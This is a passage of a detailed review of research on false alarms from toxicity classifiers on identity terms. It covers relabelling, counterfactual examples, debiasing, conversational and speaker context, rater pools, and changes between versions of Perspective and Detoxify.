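Zhou and colleagues concluded that correcting biased labels works better than debiasing a model trained on them. To correct for dialect, they used the language model GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation non-toxic, they changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. They changed 954 labels among 8,260 tweets in African American English and retrained the classifier.

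The new labels reduced the association between dialect and toxicity more than the debiasing methods had. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling also did better on dialect than their own method, which had lowered the false positive rate on African American English from 16.9% to 14.0%. But a translation into another dialect normally keeps words such as "gay" and "black", so this procedure does little to correct the association between identity terms and toxicity in the labels. In the Founta tweets, Lu and colleagues counted 244 toxic and 76 non-toxic tweets containing "black", so 76% were toxic.

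### Testing the released classifier

The researchers released a classifier called ToxDect, which Jin and colleagues later tested with the 333 HateCheck templates that differ only in the group they name. According to Jin and colleagues, its training data included the relabeled tweets. Its Hugging Face page, *Toxic language detection*, states only that it was trained on tweets and refers readers to the research paper for details.

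ToxDect had the largest identity bias of the models tested. On average, it scored a sentence about Black people 33.9 percentage points higher than the median for the seven versions of the same sentence. Its scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a shift this large usually changes its decision. Like all the other models, it gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people.

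Relabelling targeted dialect, so this result does not show that it failed at its purpose. The result also does not show that relabelling made identity-term bias worse, because Jin and colleagues did not test the same classifier trained on the original labels. Part of the 33.9 points may also come from the classifier detecting hate against Black people more reliably than hate against other groups, since the average includes hateful templates.

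A second test supports that interpretation. It used GPT-HateCheck, a set of more varied sentences that a language model wrote about the same seven groups. Jin and colleagues compared ToxDect with the one-billion-parameter and eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built from a language model.

| Group | Hate found by ToxDect | Hate found by Llama Guard 3, 1B | Hate found by Llama Guard 3, 8B |
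|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25% | 79% | 83% |
| Trans people | 35% | 83% | 95% |
| Gay people | 81% | 97% | 99% |
| Black people | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Disabled people | 23% | 76% | 93% |
| Muslims | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| Immigrants | 36% | 81% | 79% |

ToxDect found nearly all the hate against Black people and Muslims but only about a quarter of the hate against women and disabled people. Many of the sentences it flagged were harmless, including 30% of those about Black people. It correctly classified 85% of harmless sentences that expressed a positive emotion, but only 48% of those that expressed a negative one, such as sadness about discrimination or disapproval of an insult.

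The larger Llama Guard model had less identity bias than the smaller one and did better on most groups. It correctly judged 94% of the harmless sentences with negative emotions, compared with 85% for the smaller model. But for both models, 12% of the flagged sentences about Black people were harmless, while the larger model's figure for every other group was 1% or less. These shares of flagged sentences also depend on how many hateful sentences about each group the test contains.

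Jin and colleagues then tried to correct the bias by subtracting each group's average shift from the model's score. This made almost no difference to ToxDect or Llama Guard. If ToxDect gives a harmless sentence about Black people a score of 0.99, subtracting 0.339 leaves 0.65, still above a threshold of 0.5. The correction worked better on Perspective, whose scores are more spread out. Perspective detected 78% of the hate against women, up from 62%, while the share of flagged sentences about women that were hateful fell only from 98% to 95%.

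### Edited examples that change the label

Another way to teach a classifier context is to train it on pairs of nearly identical sentences with different labels. People create counterfactually augmented data by editing existing texts just enough to change the correct label, for example by turning a sexist tweet into a non-sexist one. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such data reduces false alarms on identity terms.

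The classifiers were a simple word-based model and BERT, each trained with and without edited examples. For hate speech, edited texts made up about half of the training data. For sexism, they made up a quarter, and all of them were non-sexist because the available data had no edits that turned non-sexist texts into sexist ones. One test used real posts, taken from other sources, that contain identity or gendered words. The other used HateCheck, but the sexism classifiers were tested only on its cases about women. In each cell below, the first figure is for training without edited examples and the second is for training with them.

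| Classifier | Test | False positive rate | Missed hate or sexism |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, hate speech | Real posts | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Word-based, hate speech | Real posts | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
| BERT, sexism | Real posts | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Word-based, sexism | Real posts | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
| BERT, hate speech | HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Word-based, hate speech | HateCheck | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |
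| BERT, sexism | HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Word-based, sexism | HateCheck | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |

The retrained classifiers raised more false alarms in seven of the eight comparisons, but they missed less toxic content in all eight. On the real posts, the retrained BERT sexism classifier caught about 365 more of the 1,178 sexist posts than the original did, and wrongly flagged about 220 more of the 1,046 others. This could be an improvement for a site that mainly wants to catch sexism. Sen and colleagues report results at only one threshold per classifier, so the experiment does not show whether raising the retrained classifiers' thresholds could have removed the extra false alarms while still catching more toxic content than the originals.

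False alarms were also a problem on data from the same source as the training data, where the BERT sexism classifier's false positive rate on tweets with gendered words rose from 21% to 41%.

The result depends on whether the edits change the identity or gendered word itself or make a more general change, such as adding "not". On HateCheck, BERT had the highest false positive rate when all its edited examples changed the identity or gendered word. Removing "women" from a sexist sentence produces a harmless example without the word, which can make "women" an even stronger sign of sexism in the training data. Mixing both kinds of edit reduced false positives for hate speech without lowering F1.

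The one clear success was the BERT hate speech classifier on HateCheck. Sen and colleagues found that the edited examples helped it classify friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the edits in its training data changed emotional words, and many of HateCheck's paired statements differ in the same way. The same classifier produced more false positives on real posts, so the HateCheck result is probably due largely to the similarity between the test and the training data.

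### Debiasing the language model first

If the false alarms came from associations about social groups that BERT and similar models learned from general text, removing those associations before fine-tuning should help. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) tested this in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT.

They used a method called SentDebias. A language model represents each sentence as a list of numbers, h. The method compares sentences that differ only in a group word, finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on in which their representations differ most, and removes those directions:

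h′ = h − Σ (h · vₖ) vₖ

The researchers used this method to debias language models separately for gender, race and religion, then fine-tuned each model on Jigsaw's labelled comments. They tested the classifiers on 55,476 comments, many of which they made by swapping the identity mentioned, so that every group appeared in the same contexts. For comparison, they fine-tuned the untreated language models on training comments with swapped identities. Unlike counterfactually augmented data, these comments kept their original labels.

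The table gives the percentage-point difference in false positive rate between marginalised and other groups, such as Black and Asian people compared with white people. It leaves out BERT's results for gender because the published figures for the original model conflict.

| Classifier and attribute | Original | Language model debiased first | Swapped training comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, gender | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
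| ALBERT, race | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ALBERT, religion | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| BERT, race | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| BERT, religion | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| RoBERTa, gender | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa, race | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa, religion | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Debiasing the language model before training the toxicity classifier widened the gap in five of the eight comparisons and narrowed it in two, one of them by only 0.1 points. The differences are small, but they give no sign that the debiasing carries over to the classifier. This agrees with Steed and colleagues, who found that bias in the fine-tuning data matters more than bias already in the language model.

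The result is more surprising because models with more bias on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes in language models, also tended to produce less fair classifiers, as measured on the balanced test comments. But other tests of stereotypes gave mixed or opposite results, and a correlation across three models is weak evidence of a cause. Elsafoury and colleagues suggest that current methods of debiasing language models may be superficial.

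Applying SentDebias after fine-tuning reduced the false positive gap to zero in most cases, but it also lowered the classifiers' AUCs to around 0.5, the level of random guessing.

Swapping identities in the training comments worked much better, narrowing the gap in seven of the eight comparisons and slightly raising AUC for all three models. However, the retrained classifiers flagged more comments, including more harmless ones, so the narrower gap need not mean fewer false alarms for any group. *Thesis Distillation* (Elsafoury, 2023), a later summary of this work, also warns that swapped training data may have looked best because the researchers made the test comments the same way.

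## Experiments that add conversation, speaker and annotator context

The classifiers described so far use only the text of a comment. Researchers have also tried adding context, such as the comment it replies to or the identity of its author. Others have had raters from a group label the training comments about that group.

### How often the previous comment changes a label

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a comment that raters called toxic only when they could not see the one before it. On a Wikipedia Talk page, an editor asked, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" The previous comment had said that people might misinterpret a flame on top of a gay pride emblem, and the editor was asking how.

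Two separate groups of crowd workers judged 250 randomly chosen Talk comments, with three workers from each group judging each comment. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it, so the lack of context caused more missed abuse than false alarms.

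Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison on 10,000 Civil Comments. Five new raters judged each comment with the previous one in view, and the researchers compared their answers with the original ratings, which about ten people per comment had given without it:

Context sensitivity = share of raters who call the comment toxic without context − share who do so with context

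The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments when raters saw the context, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. These figures exaggerate the effect of context. If one of ten raters calls a comment toxic, the share is 0.1, which is impossible with five raters. Only 5.3% of comments changed between toxic and non-toxic, almost the same as in the Wikipedia experiment.

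Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier one, but context mostly lowered toxicity ratings on Civil Comments and mostly raised them on Wikipedia. The new raters may simply have been more lenient than the original ones, since the two groups worked at different times and under different arrangements.

Some of the comments whose toxicity ratings changed most when raters saw the context are harmless mentions of gay people. In one, a commenter asked whether a petrol station attendant should be able to refuse service to a gay man, in reply to someone defending a baker's right to refuse to make a cake. Without context, 60% of raters called the comment toxic, and none did with context. For a comment asking whether an earlier commenter was implying that a judge is gay, the share fell from 83% to 20%. Context can also reveal hostility, and the share rose from 0% to 60%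 for a comment arguing against gay marriage. Classifiers trained on Civil Comments learn from labels given without context, so some of the association between "gay" and toxicity may come from raters who misunderstood a reply. These are selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how often context changes the ratings of comments that mention an identity.

### Classifiers that read the previous comment

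To test whether classifiers benefit from context, Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected labels for another 20,000 Talk comments, half from raters who saw the context and half from raters who did not. They trained neural networks, including BERT, with and without the previous comment as input, and tested them against labels from raters who had seen the context. BERT trained on labels given with context had an AUC of 0.735, with or without the previous comment in its input.

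They also joined the two comments for classifiers already trained on much larger data sets without context. Perspective's AUC rose from 0.793 to 0.819, and that of a BERT model trained on 100,000 Civil Comments rose from 0.781 to 0.817. Neither gain was statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that context-sensitive comments were too rare to teach the models anything or to affect the test. But in the sample of 250, nine of the 16 comments that raters called toxic with context had seemed harmless without it, so context-sensitive comments were not rare among the toxic ones. The overall shortage of toxic comments may matter more. The 10,000 comments labelled with context included only 151 toxic ones, which leaves about 90 for training and 30 for each test.

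Xenos and colleagues found that adding the previous comment reduced Perspective's error only on comments whose toxicity share changed by at least 0.2 in context. Part of that gain may have little to do with understanding the conversation, because most context-sensitive comments were less toxic in context, and any added text that lowers the score would tend to reduce the error.

They therefore trained BERT to find comments for which context matters, so that future data sets could include more of them. The model receives only the comment, which is often enough, since a reply such as "NO!!" clearly depends on what came before. Of 250 comments it selected from Civil Comments, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random ones. A comment counted as context-sensitive if the change in the share exceeded the combined standard errors of the two groups of raters, a looser standard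 than a changed label. A site could use such a model to decide when moderators need to read the previous comment. The researchers did not train a toxicity classifier on the enriched data, so they did not test whether this would reduce false alarms.

### Telling hate from counterspeech

Context matters more in arguments about hate. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, used a list of hate words to find 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments and replies. Raters labelled each reply as hate, counter-hate (which challenges or condemns hate) or neutral. One group saw both the comment and the reply, and another saw only the reply.

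Raters who saw the conversation and raters who saw only the reply gave different labels to 38.3% of replies. Of the replies that the first group called counter-hate, the second group called 55.1% neutral and 18.7% hate. For example, "You're a sick person" seems hateful until one reads the abusive comment it answers. The two groups were made up of different people, so ordinary disagreement between raters also contributed to the 38.3%.

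The researchers then trained RoBERTa on the labels annotators gave when they saw the context. Adding the previous comment to the model's input raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.61. When they also used less reliable labels and first trained the model to recognise agreement and disagreement, F1 was 0.61 without the previous comment and 0.64 with it. They describe the improvement as significant, but they compared the model that scored 0.64 with the one that scored 0.58, which had neither the context nor the extra training. Context accounts for only half of that 0.06 difference.

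| Study | How the researchers chose comments | Labels | Labels that differ when raters see the previous comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | At random from Wikipedia Talk | Toxic or not | 5.2% |
| Xenos and colleagues | At random from Civil Comments | Toxic or not | 5.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Reddit conversations containing hate words | Hate, counter-hate or neutral | 38.3% |

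The choice of comments and labels explains much of the disagreement between these studies. A random comment is seldom toxic or ambiguous, while a reply to a hateful remark often repeats or answers it. Counter-hate responds to another comment, so raters often cannot recognise it without seeing that comment. With only two labels, a change from counter-hate to neutral would have left the label unchanged. The Reddit result is mainly about insults and replies to them, and is weak evidence about sentences such as "I am a gay man".

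Other experiments also had mixed results. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists studies in which article titles, usernames or earlier comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, and others in which context made no difference or hurt performance. In one of the negative studies, Menini and colleagues (2021) relabelled some of the Founta tweets with the conversation visible. According to Xenos and colleagues, classifiers given the conversation did far worse on these new labels than classifiers without the conversation did on labels made without it. But both the labels and the input differed in that comparison, so the new labels may have been harder to predict.

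### Conversation in newer models

A later experiment suggests that classifiers may make little use of a previous comment even when they receive it. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, fine-tuned four multilingual models on 7,388 pairs of comments in English and Danish. They trained each model to predict whether a reply was hateful, whether it was constructive, and whether it agreed with the previous comment. In each cell below, the first figure is for a model given only the reply and the second is for one given both comments.

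| Model | Average F1 | F1, hateful replies | F1, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.813 → 0.816 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.72 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.816 → 0.820 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.71 → 0.72 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.806 → 0.786 | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.69 → 0.67 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.790 → 0.793 | 0.55 → 0.37 | 0.66 → 0.68 |

Detection of hateful replies improved in only one model and became much worse in another. A model can't properly judge whether a reply agrees with a comment it hasn't been given, yet adding that comment raised agreement F1 by at most 0.02. The models apparently predicted agreement from the tone of the reply and gained little from the added comment. This suggests that joining two comments together is a poor way to teach a model of this size to use conversation, but it is only weak evidence that conversation is useless.

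Larger language models may use conversation better. In *Words Like Knives* (2025), three of them were significantly better at recognising problematic remarks in a dispute when they could read the whole conversation. Background about the speakers helped less reliably. When the speaker's backstory was negative, two of the models, LLaMA and Gemini, rated remarks as more problematic than people did. The experiment was about personal relationships and did not test identity terms, but a model moderating comments could make the same error if it is given a description of the author.

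### Telling a model who is speaking

The speaker's identity adds nothing to "I am a gay man", because the sentence already states it. It matters most for reclaimed slurs.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a test from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned 109 tweets into templates and filled each with eight words in turn, all of which have been used as slurs against LGBTQ people. Two of six transgender or non-binary annotators judged each sentence twice, once as if its author belonged to the group named and once as if the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group and 82.4% when they assumed the author did not.

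The definition of harm produced some of this difference. Nine of its eleven criteria, including attacking a minority or using a slur as an insult, apply only to outsiders. The researchers also removed 88 cases that one annotator labeled "harmful" and the other "not harmful", so the remaining sentences are clearer than the original set.

The researchers tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). All five did poorly on sentences by authors in the group, mostly because they flagged harmless sentences as harmful. The researchers had chosen tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic, so its results are not a fair estimate of its usual error rate. The language models received one of three prompts. The first gave the definition of harm, the second added whether the author belonged to the group, and the third added four worked examples with explanations.

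Even with the author's group named, F1 on sentences by authors in that group stayed at 0.39 or lower. With worked examples, F1 rose to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for LLaMA 2 but fell to 0.30 for Mistral.

F1 understates how much LLaMA 2 improved with the worked examples. If 15.5% of the sentences were harmful, its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 70% of the harmless ones with the basic prompt, 77% when the prompt also gave the author's group, and 21% with the worked examples. With those examples, however, recall fell from 0.90 to 0.78, and six in ten of the sentences it flagged were still harmless.

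In 464 sentences, wording such as "us" suggested that the author belonged to the group. No model had an F1 above 0.24 on these. The researchers take this as a sign that the models ignore such clues, but probably only 15 of the sentences were harmful, since the published recall figures are all close to multiples of one fifteenth. With so few harmful sentences, even a modest false positive rate gives a very low F1.

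A regression gives more direct evidence that the models relied on single words. With the basic prompt, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' answers. The slur's influence on the models shrank as the prompts included more context.

Nearly all of this evidence is about slurs. The exception is "queer", which Dorn and colleagues included among their eight words but Dixon and colleagues listed as an ordinary identity term. Dorn and colleagues left testing neutral words such as "gay" to future work. Reclaimed slurs are also harder to classify than most in-group language, and in *SLAyiNG* (2025), Detoxify made more mistakes on them than on a broader set of queer slang.

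### Reclaimed slurs without an agreed answer

Dorn and colleagues could score the models because their annotators mostly agreed. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found far less agreement. They collected 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people or women, and asked members of each community to judge the posts about their own group. Agreement, out of a possible 1, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women.

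The annotators received no training, which probably lowered agreement, and there were only 21 sets of answers. Interviews with seven annotators suggested that people's own history with a word shaped their answers. The researchers also asked whether each post should be reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether it should be if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for authors outside the group.

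In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3, on the same posts. None reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

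That is discouraging for anyone hoping to correct false alarms by writing a better policy. But the annotators barely agreed with one another, which limits how reliably a model can match their labels. The systems also did worst on the slur that annotators agreed on least. The general models tested date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

A classifier on a real site would also have to find out who is speaking. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) use a tweet and its author's profile to estimate how likely the author is to be LGBTQ+. They then combine that estimate with features from a hate speech model to decide whether a slur is reclaimed. A site that used this method would be guessing people's sexual orientation or gender identity, and a wrong guess could excuse abuse or block a harmless post.

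### Labels from different groups of raters

Changing the raters does not require knowing anything about the author, and it has been tested on neutral identity terms. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues asked three pools of American raters to label the same 25,500 Civil Comments. One pool was LGBTQ, one was African American, and the control pool was neither. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people, a third African Americans, and a third neither. Each pool gave 127,500 ratings, five per comment. The researchers report using hundreds of raters but do not give the size of each pool.

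Average differences between the pools were small. The control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ raters. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 9.6% toxic. The difference between control and African American raters was not statistically significant.

The pools disagreed more about particular comments. For about one comment in eight, a specialised pool's average differed from the control's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no difference. Four of five control raters but no LGBTQ raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and all the LGBTQ raters but no control raters called it toxic. With only five ratings per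 pool, some of these gaps must be due to chance, and the specialised pools rated comments as more toxic than the control did about as often as they rated them less toxic.

The researchers then trained a BERT model on each pool's labels. All three models were trained on the same comments, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels better than most retraining experiments do. The researchers measured BPSN AUC on template sentences. A low value points to false alarms on harmless mentions. The words in brackets compare each result with the control model.

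| Identity term | Trained on LGBTQ raters' labels | Trained on African American raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.89 (slightly better) | 0.81 (worse) |
| queer | 0.90 (better) | 0.56 (worse) |
| homosexual | 0.96 (better) | 0.54 (no improvement reported) |
| Muslim | 0.98 (better) | 0.94 (better) |

The control model's result for "gay" must lie between 0.81 and 0.89, so the LGBTQ raters' labels improved it by less than 0.08. For "Muslim" the control's result was below 0.94, so the same labels improved it by more than 0.04. The low results in the other column are more striking, because a result of 0.54 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scores higher than a toxic sentence about someone else almost half the time.

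These results show that labels alone can change how a classifier treats a neutral identity term. They do not show that raters from one minority will correct bias against another, or even that rater identity caused all of the differences. The results cover only one model per pool, and separate training runs on the same labels can also give different results. The LGBTQ raters were not selected for being Muslim, yet their labels helped with "Muslim", so something other than belonging to the named group must have contributed.

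Results on other tests were mixed. On HateCheck, overall AUC was 0.792 for the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels, 0.746 for the control and 0.709 for the model trained on African American raters' labels. On Civil Comments the order reversed, with AUCs of 0.869, 0.903 and 0.914 respectively. The Civil Comments labels come from ordinary raters, so a model that has learned a different standard will score lower for applying it. Goyal and colleagues do not report false positive rates on real comments that mention each group, so we cannot tell whether a site using the LGBTQ raters' labels would block fewer harmless comments.

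Differences between raters other than identity also affect labels. Chance and colleagues describe work by Al Kuwatly and colleagues (2020), who found that classifiers performed differently when the raters differed in first language, age or education. Beliefs and experience also matter. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Waseem (2016) in which amateur raters were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel tweets as racist or sexist. But activists' labels can carry a different kind of bias. When Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on labels from experts, it flagged tweets in African American English as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English.

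## Successive versions of released classifiers compared

Researchers built most of the retrained models described so far for single experiments. Jigsaw and Unitary have also released classifiers for websites to use that include measures to reduce bias, and a few tests compare an earlier release with a later one. These comparisons are more relevant to websites but harder to interpret, because developers usually change several things between releases.

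### Perspective's first and sixth models

Jigsaw added balancing data, the extra harmless text that Dixon and colleagues had tested, between the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. Borkan and colleagues scored the same texts with both versions, and the table gives some of their results on template sentences. Each cell lists the first version's figure, then the sixth's. A low BPSN AUC points to false alarms, and a positive gap means that harmless sentences with the term tend to score higher than other harmless sentences.

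| Term | BPSN AUC | Average equality gap, non-toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.35 → 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.26 → 0.32 |

The first version scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time, and the sixth did so 9% of the time. For "gay", the share fell from 43% to 16%. BNSP AUC stayed at 1.0 for both words, so there is no sign that the change made the model rank abuse of gay people too low.

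The gaps improved much less. A gap of 0.47 for "gay" means that harmless sentences with the word still outscored other harmless sentences about 97% of the time, compared with 98% before. The gap grew for "bisexual", "queer" and "black", though the scores of sentences with these words may not have risen. The gap depends on rank, so it could have grown only because the added data lowered the scores of sentences about other groups.

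Both measures can be correct even when one improves and the other doesn't. Suppose that toxic sentences score 0.9 and most harmless ones score 0.1, and that retraining lowers the harmless sentences about gay people from 0.95 to 0.85. These sentences now score below all the toxic ones, so BPSN AUC rises from 0 to 1. The gap stays at its maximum of 0.5 because they still score above all the other harmless sentences. A site that rejects comments scoring above 0.8 would still reject all the harmless sentences about gay people.

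The first version also had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay", so it could already separate toxic template sentences about gay people from harmless ones, but it scored both kinds too high. On these simple sentences, retraining mainly lowered the scores of harmless mentions and could do little to improve the model's use of context.

### The same versions on real comments

The first version did worse on real comments. Among Civil Comments of fewer than 100 characters that refer to gay or lesbian people, its scores for toxic and non-toxic comments overlapped almost entirely. The sixth version gave the non-toxic comments somewhat lower scores. It did better than the first on short comments for most identities and most measures, but Borkan and colleagues found much less change when they included comments of all lengths.

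Comment length explains much of the difference. The imbalance in the training data was greatest among short comments, so Jigsaw added most of the new text at those lengths. The first version was also more biased on short comments, which left more room for improvement there. Template sentences are short too, and they use the kind of identity terms that the balancing targeted. In a long comment, many other words affect the classifier's score, and adding a few thousand harmless passages containing "gay" does little to change their effect.

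Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding from 2023 that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If this limit already applied in 2019, some of the long comments in the test were scored only on their opening lines.

For some groups, results did not improve even on short comments. Borkan and colleagues name black and Asian people, and note that Jigsaw had added no harmless text for either. This may matter little for Asian people, who were among the groups with the least bias to begin with, but comments about black people were among those with the most. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues analysed, "black" was only slightly more common in toxic comments than overall, so checking for over-represented words would have revealed little to correct.

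These exceptions suggest that the added data caused the gains. The comparison is not controlled, because Jigsaw released the sixth model after several intermediate versions and may have changed other parts of the training. But a generally better model should have improved on every group and at every length, whereas the gains came mostly where Jigsaw had added data. This pattern also suggests that the model learned about particular words at particular lengths, rather than acquiring a general habit of judging identity terms by their context.

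### Later versions of Perspective

No equally detailed comparison exists for later versions, but *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) offers a rough check. The researchers had a language model continue a large set of prompts and scored the results with Perspective. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations but in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. For a language model trained on text that had been strictly filtered for toxicity with Perspective, the word appeared in 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5.

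Language models can produce real abuse of gay people, so a high share doesn't prove that the classifier is raising false alarms. One researcher therefore read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The jump to 30.2% is probably a side effect of the filtering. When a language model writes little real abuse, the classifier has less to flag correctly, so false alarms make up more of what it flags.

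Jigsaw then designed a new classifier that reads text character by character, without a fixed vocabulary, and works across many languages. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. They trained it on 38 million labelled records and again added data to reduce bias. On English comments from Perspective's own traffic, it scored 0.977, compared with 0.974 for the existing service. They call the new model "reasonably unbiased", but the English score is not enough to confirm this. Comments that mention any one group are a small part of the traffic, so the overall score could rise by 0.003 while performance on those comments became much better or much worse.

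### Scores that change without notice

A site can use the same service for years without knowing that the model behind it has changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such changes in Perspective. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that other researchers had scored with Perspective by September 2020. The number of openings scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a 46% drop, though the paper states 49%. About 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way.

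The set was built so that 25% of its full sentences fell into each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, 49% were in the lowest quarter and 5% in the highest.

The words "black" and "white" were prominent in the openings that no longer counted as toxic, which would fit a weaker association between racial terms and toxicity. But Pozzobon and colleagues show this only in a picture of frequent words, and they did not have people judge which of the reclassified texts were harmless. When scores fall in general, any word that is common in borderline texts will also be common in those that drop below the threshold, whether or not the model now treats that word differently.

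The largest changes in toxicity scores had little to do with identity. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the largest increases were for texts with compound or altered swear words. A switch to a character-level model could produce both patterns, because such models handle rare or oddly spelled words better.

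Scores could also change within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a method other researchers had recently published for making language models less toxic. They took the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, and the average of these scores fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the texts were identical. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop. Jigsaw announced some updates to an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

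This drift creates a false impression of progress on identity-term bias. If every score falls by a third, a site with a fixed threshold will block fewer harmless comments about gay people, but also fewer abusive ones, and the model may still rank them in exactly the same order. A fair test would run both versions on the same labelled texts, as Borkan and colleagues did. Outside researchers could not do this, because Perspective did not let them call earlier models.

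### Detoxify's two models

Detoxify lets users choose between models, including "original" and "unbiased". The documentation in Unitary's *Detoxify* makes clear that these are two different classifiers, although their names suggest a before-and-after comparison.

| | "original" | "unbiased" |
|---|---|---|
| Language model underneath | BERT | RoBERTa |
| Training data at first release | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments |
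| Published score | 0.986 | 0.936 |
| What the score measures | Average AUC over six kinds of toxicity | Overall AUC combined with AUCs for nine identity groups |
| Best score in the same Jigsaw contest | 0.989 | 0.947 |

The "original" and "unbiased" scores measure different things, so the five-point gap between them does not show that reducing bias made "unbiased" less accurate. Three quarters of the "unbiased" score comes from the group AUCs, with extra weight on the groups where the model does worst. If its overall AUC were 0.97, for example, the three group parts would have to average about 0.925 to give 0.936. The "original" score includes no group AUCs and comes from different comments. Each score can only be compared with others from the same contest. In their respective contests, both models came close to the winning entries, which combined several classifiers.

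To train "unbiased", Unitary adapted the loss of the contest's second-placed entry:

Loss = weighted toxicity loss + identity loss

Unitary's model also predicts which of nine groups a comment mentions, and its toxicity loss gives more weight to comments with identity labels. This is close to the two-task method of Vaidya and colleagues. Unitary reports that its model makes less biased predictions on harmless sentences with identity terms, but it gives example scores rather than false positive rates for the two models.

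The models have also changed since their release. Unitary replaced "unbiased" in September 2021 with a version trained on the Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments, according to a copy of Detoxify's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The contest score rose from 93.64 to 93.74 out of 100. The documentation on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, warns that the copies there give different results from the Detoxify library. Two researchers who report testing "unbiased" may therefore have tested different models.

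### The two models on the same sentences

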